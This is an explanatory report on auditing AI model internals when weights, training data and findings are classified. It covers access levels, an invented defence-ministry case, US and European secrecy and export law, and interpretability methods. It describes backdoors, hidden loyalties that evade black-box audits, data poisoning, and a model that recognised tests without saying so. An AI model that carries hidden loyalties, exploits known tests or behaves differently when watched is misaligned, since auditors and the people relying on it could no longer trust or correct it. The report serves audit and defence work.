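# Running interpretability audits when weights, data and findings are classified

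## What an interpretability audit inspects and which parts of it can be secret

An interpretability audit examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model's internal numbers as well as its answers. Auditors use it to test claims they cannot settle from the answers alone, such as the claim that nobody has planted a hidden instruction in the model. Governments have a growing reason to want such audits, because armed forces and intelligence services now run commercial models on classified networks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to deploy their systems on these networks. An auditor working there may have to inspect a model that its maker will not hand over, trained on documents that few people are allowed to read, and then report to officials who are not allowed to repeat the findings.

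### What there is to inspect

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns a text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic until it arrives at a probability for each possible next word. The stored numbers that do the multiplying are the weights. Training sets them, they normally stay fixed while the model is in use, and whoever copies them has the model. Stripped of detail, one layer computes

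h = f(Wx)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is the layer's table of weights, f is a simple fixed function and h is the list that goes on to the next layer.

Lists such as x and h are the activations. The model computes new ones for every input, and they can contain information that doesn't appear in the answer. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one property from them, such as whether the text concerns a certain country. Gradients measure how much a chosen result, such as the probability of a particular answer, changes relative to a small change in a weight or an input number. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights, and an auditor can use them to search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

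Training data are the texts used to produce the weights. An outsider can sometimes reconstruct pieces of them by querying the model, even though it does not store them as files. A model trained on secret documents could therefore leak them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists tests for such leakage among its audit techniques.

### How much an auditor gets to see

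Most of the terms for an auditor's access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies the three levels of access used there to AI and adds two categories, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, search by trial and error |
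| Grey-box | Some internals, such as word probabilities or some activations | The above, plus attacks guided by those internals |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the weights, but no copy of them | The above, plus gradient-based attacks, interpretability and further training |
| White-box | Full use of the weights | The same tests, with the ability to copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on the data and on how the developer built the model |

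The boundaries between these access categories are not fixed. Casper and colleagues reserve interpretability for white-box access, while Tlaie and Farrell count methods that need only one layer's activations as grey-box. The last row is easy to overlook, but an auditor who has all the weights may still have no right to see any training documents.

Testing a model's outputs can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every input. The model's internals offer another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect replies and look for pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence against this sort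 of pandering than many even-handed replies, though it is not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer. Someone who collects enough pairs of x and Wx can work out W by linear algebra, so an auditor might obtain the weights without access to the file that stores them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that an auditor who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next.

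When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked almost entirely from outputs, as far as was publicly known. Since then, opinion has changed more than practice. By mid-2026, researchers in companies, universities and state institutes broadly agreed that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure facilities can provide it with limited security risk. They had not agreed on which access each test requires, and the facilities in use were less advanced than those engineers knew how to build. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators still often got only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

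### An invented case: the ministry's model

Suppose a defence ministry licenses a language model from a commercial developer and trains it further on intelligence reports, so that it can summarise new reports and draft assessments for analysts. Before the analysts start to rely on it, the ministry asks an outside auditor to check whether the model contains a backdoor or a hidden loyalty.

The arrangement is plausible. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed a report that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, which models until then could read but not learn from. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a secure data centre approved for classified projects.

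A backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response. For example, the ministry's model might leave a report out of its summary whenever the report contains a certain odd phrase. A hidden loyalty is less sharply defined. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes it as a model's disposition to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or body while otherwise behaving normally. The ministry's model might play down whatever embarrasses one foreign government, in wording that nobody fixed beforehand.

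Lamerton and Roger built models with a narrow version of this flaw. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a freely downloadable model, to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of one politician, but only when the user had already shown extreme views that would help that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to set it off and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without those views. Five static black-box techniques detected nothing in any of the models when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, or even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation set the loyalty off. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on the three main models.

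Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read random samples of the training conversations and picked out poisoned ones, although its precision fell as the researchers diluted the poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger used models with at most 32 billion weights and tried no probes or other white-box tools, so their experiment doesn't show how much an interpretability audit would have caught. But it does give the ministry good reason to distrust a clean result from questioning alone.

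The auditor accepts the job and asks for the weights. The developer holds the original ones and keeps them from competitors, from thieves and quite possibly from the auditor, since a copy would give away the whole product. The ministry holds the adapted ones and has to keep them from any of the developer's engineers who lack clearance (the government's decision that a person may be trusted with classified information), because the adapted model might give back parts of the intelligence reports. Three sorts of secrecy can thus cover one file:

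- Commercial secrecy is a company's own decision to protect something valuable, which it enforces through contracts and trade-secret law.
- Export control is a government's restriction on which foreign countries and people may receive a technology, even when a private company owns it.
- Classification is a government's decision that disclosure would damage national security, and it confines information to cleared people who need it for their work.

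Next the auditor asks for the training data, which comes in two sets. The developer holds the original texts and keeps them from the ministry and from rivals, who could learn from them how it builds its models. The ministry holds the intelligence reports and keeps them from the developer and uncleared auditors, because a report can expose the agent or intercept behind it. Under the American plan, too, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearance to see any of it.

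A saboteur could have tampered with either body of data. An employee of the developer might have slipped documents into the first, and a foreign service might have fed the ministry false reports, hoping they would end up in the second. The saboteur may not have needed many documents. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If the data were secret, the auditor would lose the only method that worked in Lamerton and Roger's own experiment before anyone knew whom the model was loyal to.

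An auditor who cannot see the original data has to rely on the developer's claims about it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels, based partly on how much the auditor relies on such claims. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

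The auditor's own tests are a third secret. The auditor keeps them from the developer and from whoever adapted the model, because people who know the tests can train a model to pass them and leave the flaw in place. The ministry may also want the tests classified, since a list of suspicious phrases and suspected beneficiaries would show an adversary what the ministry's counter-intelligence officers know. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors detected something only after they learned the beneficiary's name, so an auditor who does not know the ministry's suspicions is at a serious disadvantage.

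American policy already provides for some secrecy in AI testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders standard methods for testing AI in national security "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only where appropriate.

Finally, the auditor writes up the findings, and the ministry decides who can read them. If the auditor has found a trigger phrase, anyone who reads the report and can get text in front of the model could use the phrase, so the ministry will keep the report from adversaries at least until it has repaired or withdrawn the system. It may also withhold the report from the developer if it suspects the developer's staff, even though the developer may be the only party able to repair the original model. A clean result is sensitive too, because a saboteur whose backdoor survived would learn that the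 auditor missed it. These good reasons for secrecy can also hide less respectable ones, since a ministry that has bought a compromised model, or a developer that has sold one, would rather nobody knew.

### Who has to be convinced

The auditor's conclusion is useful only if people other than the auditor believe it, and most of those people can see very little. In the invented case, each of them could see roughly the following.

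| Audience | Weights | Training data | Auditor's tests | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator (the ministry) | The adapted model | Its own reports | Those it helped to design | All |
| The developer | The original model | The original texts | None in advance | What the ministry passes on |
| Legislators | None | None | A description at most | A closed briefing |
| An allied government | None | Reports it supplied itself | A description at most | A summary, if the ministry shares one |
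| A rival government | None | None | None | Public statements |
| The public | None | None | None | Public statements |

The operator can see more of the system than anyone else, but it can't see what the supplier did to the model. Under White House policy, US agencies must ensure that neither an adversary nor a company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which their personnel depend. An agency that did not train the original model can write this condition into a contract. To find out whether something is already hidden in the weights, the agency has to inspect them, and it needs the developer's help to do that properly.

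That help may be hard to get. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US case in which the operator and developer ended up in court. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms, designated the company a supply chain risk, and by September 2026 had moved about 90% of the classified work to other suppliers' models. The dispute was over terms of use, not a backdoor, but a developer in that position would have good reason to doubt an adverse finding from a secret audit commissioned by its opponent, and the opponent would have as much reason to doubt the developer's assurances.

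Legislators depend on what the executive chooses to tell them. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy. A closed briefing from the invented ministry might satisfy a committee, but it would do little if the committee did not trust the ministry.

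Foreign governments want different assurances. An ally that receives the ministry's assessments needs to know that no one has tampered with the model that drafts them, and may run the same commercial model itself. A rival is more likely to ask whether the ministry is keeping a promise, such as never connecting the model to weapons, and will assume that public statements are self-serving.

The public often learns little more than that a programme exists. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the US National Security Agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of AI models, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. Similarly, the White House's June memorandum on AI in national security is public, but it provides for a classified annex.

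## The rules that make weights, data and findings secret

A developer that keeps its weights secret for commercial reasons can choose to show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but neither of them can waive a government's secrecy rules. In the United States, those rules come from the classification system, a separate law on nuclear information, and export control, and each affects a different part of an audit. To show how, this section assumes that the ministry in the invented case is American.

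### How information becomes classified

Most classification is based on a presidential order, so a president can rewrite the rules without Congress. The current order is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, was still applying the order in August 2026, when it issued its notice *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026).

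Information is first classified when an authorized official decides that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and can describe that damage. This is called original classification. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also concern one of eight subjects, which include military plans, intelligence sources and the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. This last condition excludes most of the AI industry's secrets. If a company trains a model with its own money on its own data, officials ordinarily cannot classify the weights, however dangerous the model is.

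Derivative classification needs no such official. Anyone who copies, summarises or rephrases classified information, or puts it into a new form, must carry the old marking to the new document. If the auditor's report paraphrases a Secret intelligence report, the paraphrase is Secret too.

It is less clear whether weights are a "new form" of the reports used to train them, because the order predates large language models and does not mention weights. But the ministry's adapted weights might leak the reports, so a cautious security officer would classify the weights at the highest level of anything in the training set. The same caution applies to the activations that an auditor records while the model processes a Secret report.

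For the most sensitive material, a reader needs a clearance, a job that requires the material, and approval for its compartment, which is a restricted set of information with its own list of readers. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect particular sources and methods. A clerk in an ordinary archive can remove the files a reader isn't approved for, but training mixes the information together. If the ministry's reports came from five compartments, nobody could identify which weights hold information from any one of them, so the auditor would probably need approval for all five.

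Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless items, which is called classification by compilation. The items must together reveal a connection that none reveals alone, and that connection must meet the ordinary standard for classification. A large number of items is not enough by itself. Suppose the ministry adds 10,000 public news articles to its training data, and most of them concern one foreign factory. The selection reveals which factory the ministry is watching, which no single article does.

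An auditor's findings can have the same problem. A list of the people, places and phrases that make the model respond strangely might contain only public names and still reveal the ministry's interests, so deleting the secret sentences would not make the report safe to publish.

The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment or to restrain competition. A ministry that had bought a compromised model therefore could not lawfully classify the audit just to hide its mistake or avoid embarrassment. But it would usually have another ground, because a backdoor is a vulnerability, and vulnerabilities are among the subjects the order allows officials to classify. People with authorized access to the information can challenge its classification, and members of the public can ask for a review. A panel of senior officials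 decides the appeals, as ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* explains.

### Nuclear knowledge, secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, makes some data secret without any official having to decide. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Data that fit this definition are secret as soon as they exist, and lawyers often call them "born secret". The government does not have to own them, and Energy Department rules provide for Restricted Data that private people produce on their own.

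Courts have not settled whether the Atomic Energy Act can stop someone from publishing a secret he worked out for himself. In 1979 a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

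Suppose a commercial language model, trained only on public texts, answers a question about nuclear weapon design. If it repeats declassified facts, the Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply. If it correctly fills a gap that the government has kept secret, the answer meets the Act's definition of Restricted Data as soon as it appears, even though nobody gave the model a secret. Whether the weights were already Restricted Data before anyone asked is a matter of interpretation. The phrase "all data" in the definition is broad enough to cover them, but on that reading a company could possess a nuclear secret with no way of knowing it.

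An interpretability audit could make matters worse, because a probe trained to separate workable designs from unworkable ones could be used to identify designs that work. The probe might be more sensitive than any single answer from the model. The auditor also couldn't easily get help with the results. Energy Department rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether publicly circulating material is accurate, so a government physicist may be unable to tell an uncleared developer that its model's answer is right.

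The ministry's model is more likely to come under this law through its training data. Intelligence reports on another country's nuclear programme can fall into a related category with its own markings, which the auditor would have to know about before handling the adapted weights.

### Export control and the foreign auditor

Export controls can apply to private property that no official could classify. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute. They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Separate State Department rules cover arms and related technical data. The ministry's adapted model would probably fall under the State Department rules, since classified technical data are on that department's list. The developer's original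 model falls under the Commerce rules.

Commerce has tried to control weights by a general rule only once. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of closed models on the control list, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Four months later the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the rule no longer restricts anyone in practice. The administration also promised a replacement, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s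 Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The deemed export rule is the awkward part of the regulations for an audit. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign, but a British researcher on a work visa in Washington does. Because the regulations don't list weights, a developer can ordinarily let that researcher inspect them without a licence. If the Commerce Department imposes a control, whether the developer needs a licence will depend on what the researcher sees.

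According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "potential access" is not enough. On that reasoning, a foreign auditor who only queries the model receives no technology, but one who opens the weights file almost certainly does. Activations fall in between. A few reveal little, but enough of them reveal the weights, so at some point as the auditor collects them, the developer has exported the technology.

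### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

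Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A dispute over a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, lay behind this concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Rozenshtein, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

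The letter was of a type called an "is informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.
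- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Both legal grounds are open to challenge. The regulation is about particular countries, yet the letter applied equally to Canadians, Britons and Russians. The same section of the statute requires interagency review and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, and four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed these steps (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),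 Commerce's AI-testing centre, makes such assessments.

The deeper objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. It also points to a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain what someone needs to mount a cyberattack. That might justify a ban on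 those answers, but the letter named the models themselves.

These arguments work well for ordinary customers but are much less useful to an auditor. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. So the letter's legal case was weakest for cutting off foreign subscribers and strongest where it would have kept a foreign auditor away from the weights.

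Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It then withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July. A customer with staff in Canada had sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The withdrawal removed what the customer was challenging, and with it the most direct route to a judgment on whether access is an export.

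Anyone planning an audit with foreign staff should allow for another such letter. It can arrive without warning during the audit and take effect immediately, and the auditor may learn of it only when the developer cuts off access.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order on the same class of models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a scheme for examining advanced models before release.

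1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
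5. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get the model early.

All of this concerns cyber capability. The order does not mention interpretability or specify whether "access" means using a model through a chat window or having its weights, so the government could run the entire scheme using only model outputs. A model with ordinary hacking skills and a hidden loyalty would fall below the threshold, and the ministry's model, which summarises reports, might well be such a model.

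The scheme does create new secrets. The benchmark is classified, so nobody outside can comment on the criteria, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will be covered. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that federal systems would hold sensitive details of many companies' models in one place and attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about model design and training data, which is the closest the scheme comes to inspecting model internals.

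### Whether the scheme amounts to licensing

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some readers took this at face value. One of the experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, by Brackett, LaRivee and colleagues, welcomes the order for managing cyber risks without even a "pseudo-regulatory" framework.

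The June letter made that position harder to hold. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the order, the letter and the secrecy together work like a licence. His best evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Conner infers that OpenAI agreed to the limited release because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI did not say so and might have had its own reasons to agree, but Kessler's testimony supports the inference. Asked what would make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

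On paper, no developer needs permission, and Just Security argued when the order appeared that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no statute behind it. But a developer that declines the voluntary route risks an export letter, and a court may not rule on the letter's legality before the product launch is ruined. To the company, this looks much like licensing, but without the safeguards of a proper licensing law, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

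The administration has not published the finished framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, foreign auditors such as the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models even without an export letter. On 29 September, the White House presented a further order and an accord with industry, which the vice president described as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

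### Britain and the European Union

Britain's classification levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, are set by government policy. The criminal penalties come chiefly from the Official Secrets Act 1989, which applies to officials and government contractors, in most cases only when a disclosure does damage. The National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power, so it can protect a company's unclassified weights. British export law covers sending controlled technology abroad, including by email, but has no general counterpart to the US deemed-export rule. A foreign auditor is therefore in an easier position in London than in Washington, unless the weights are American and a US licence condition still applies in Britain. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, treats the June events as a sign that the question of who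 may use frontier models is quietly moving out of open politics.

The European Union leaves national security to its member states. Its export regulation, like Britain's, mainly covers technology that leaves its territory. The EU differs most from the United States in having a compulsory power of inspection. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Commission officials are bound to confidentiality. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore examine a developer's original model if the company sold it in Europe, but not a version that a European ministry had adapted for its intelligence analysts.

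### The rules applied to the ministry's model

The table applies the American rules to the four secrets in the invented case. Weights and training data have two rows each because the developer and the ministry hold different versions.

| Secret | Classification | Restricted Data | Export control | Who can show it to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the developer's original | No, unless the government comes to own or control them | Only on a broad reading of the Act, if the model has worked out a nuclear secret | No licence for most foreign auditors, until Commerce sends a letter | The developer |
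| Weights: the ministry's adapted version | Very probably, at the highest level in the training data | Yes, if the reports contain any | Probably the State Department's arms rules | The ministry, if its contract with the developer allows it |
| Training data: the developer's texts | No | Unlikely | None for published texts | The developer |
| Training data: the intelligence reports | Yes, often in compartments | Possible in reports on nuclear weapons | Classification normally keeps foreigners out first | The ministry and the agencies that supplied the reports |
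| The auditor's tests | Yes, if they draw on the ministry's suspicions | Yes, if they contain undisclosed weapon data | Seldom relevant | Already the auditor's own, but the ministry decides who else may see them once they are classified |
| The findings | Yes, if they repeat the reports or describe a weakness in the system | Yes, if they confirm that a design works | Applies to technical detail that reveals the weights | The auditor writes them; the ministry decides who else may read them |

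## What inspecting a model's internals requires and what it has found

The law determines who may handle the ministry's weights, intelligence reports and findings. How much of this material an auditor has to handle depends on the inspection method. Some methods need only the activations of one layer. Others need a second copy of the model, a large body of text or days of work on expensive chips, all of which are harder to arrange in a secure facility than in an ordinary laboratory.

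### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To build a probe, the auditor collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model and records the activations h at one layer. Training then finds a list of numbers v and a constant b for which

p = σ(v · h + b)

is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once the activations are on file, an ordinary computer can usually do this in minutes, and the finished probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means gaming the test that scores a model, fast enough to monitor models as they work. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in that result.

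The finding is the probe's accuracy on new texts, which is easy to overinterpret. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* cautions that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, not causes. If all the example reports about one government came from the same embassy, the probe may have learned to recognise the embassy's style. Even a probe that detects which government a report concerns only reveals something the ministry's model should represent. The auditor wants to know whether the model then plays down whatever embarrasses that government, and must already suspect this to collect the right examples.

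A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the auditor to name a property in advance. This second network rewrites each activation as a sum,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at one point in the text. There can be many thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one word. The auditor, or another AI model, looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. A finding is a named feature that is active where it has no business to be, such as a feature for praise of a foreign leader in the summary of a harvest report.

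The volume of feature activations makes a model's internals hard to inspect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many of which concern syntax or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the model's activations over each turn of a conversation before splitting them into features. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn in 77% of comparisons. But when asked to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones. An auditor might use averaged features to decide which parts of a transcript to inspect, then use ordinary features to inspect them.

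A sparse autoencoder also has gaps, because it learns features only from the text its maker ran through the model. If the auditor trains it on public text, it may have no feature for a subject that appears only in intelligence reports, but training it on those reports probably makes the autoencoder classified as well.

Some researchers doubt that a second network is necessary. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can read most of a model's own neurons directly. His best-known evidence comes from an image model. Researchers had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the same holds for large language models, an auditor could avoid training a second network and obtaining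 the text to train it on. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

### Steering, patching and gradients

To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, the auditor has to interfere with them. Steering adds a chosen direction v, multiplied by a strength α, while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different input. For example, the auditor could have the ministry's model summarize the same unflattering report twice, changing only the name of the government, and copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the second summary then turns from frank to gentle, those activations carry what caused the change. Both methods require permission to write into the model as well as read from it. Patching also takes many runs, since the auditor has to try different layers and positions. For repeated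 checks, Tlaie and Farrell list attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used steering to test whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 planned its rhymes. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its activations at the end of that line suggested that it already planned to end the second with "rabbit". When the researchers pushed those activations towards "mouse", the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the completions were garbled. A successful intervention like this is good evidence that the activations help cause the output, but a failed one shows much less, because the information may also be stored at another layer or spread over several words.

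The auditor can use gradients to rank input words or internal features by their influence on a result, such as the probability that the summary leaves out a certain fact. The calculation runs backwards through the layers, so the auditor needs to use the weights but doesn't need to see or copy them. Tlaie and Farrell list searching for backdoors as one use of gradients, since a trigger phrase should have far more influence than its meaning warrants. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes around one input, so the search may miss a trigger that looks nothing like any text the auditor tries.

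Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used gradients to explain a puzzling answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A gradient analysis showed that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and gave that number more weight than the tool's result, which suggests that the omission wasn't deception.

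### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoder in the title of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper translates activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under inspection. The verbaliser receives a single activation h and writes a short explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to reproduce h. Training reduces the average of

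‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction R(z). The finished tools recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. This score doesn't reward truth or even readability. The explanations are readable because the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another model.

The method takes a lot of computing power. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the method's main training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation, so covering every token becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens. An auditor of the ministry's model would have to choose which passages to examine.

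The explanations also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several nearby words. They could check this only for claims about the input text, because nobody has an independent record of what a model "thinks".

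Despite its errors, the method can lead to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred, well before answering, that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An auditor without access to the training data could have formed the hypothesis but not confirmed it.

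The tool also found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's answers never mentioned the suspicion. This matters to an auditor because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The table sets out what each method requires. The last row, comparison, has its own discussion below.

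| Method | Access to the model | Text | Computing power | What a finding looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations of one layer | Labelled examples | Very little | Accuracy in detecting one property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations of one layer, in bulk | A large collection resembling what the model will process | Substantial to train, modest to run | A list of active features |
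| Steering and patching | Reading and changing activations during a run | Pairs of contrasting inputs | At least one run per change | An answer that changes |
| Gradient methods | A backward calculation through the weights | Some inputs and a chosen result | A few times an ordinary run | A ranking of influential words or features |
| Activation-to-text tool | Copies of the weights for training, then activations | A large general collection | Days on many chips to train, slow to run | A paragraph with some false details |
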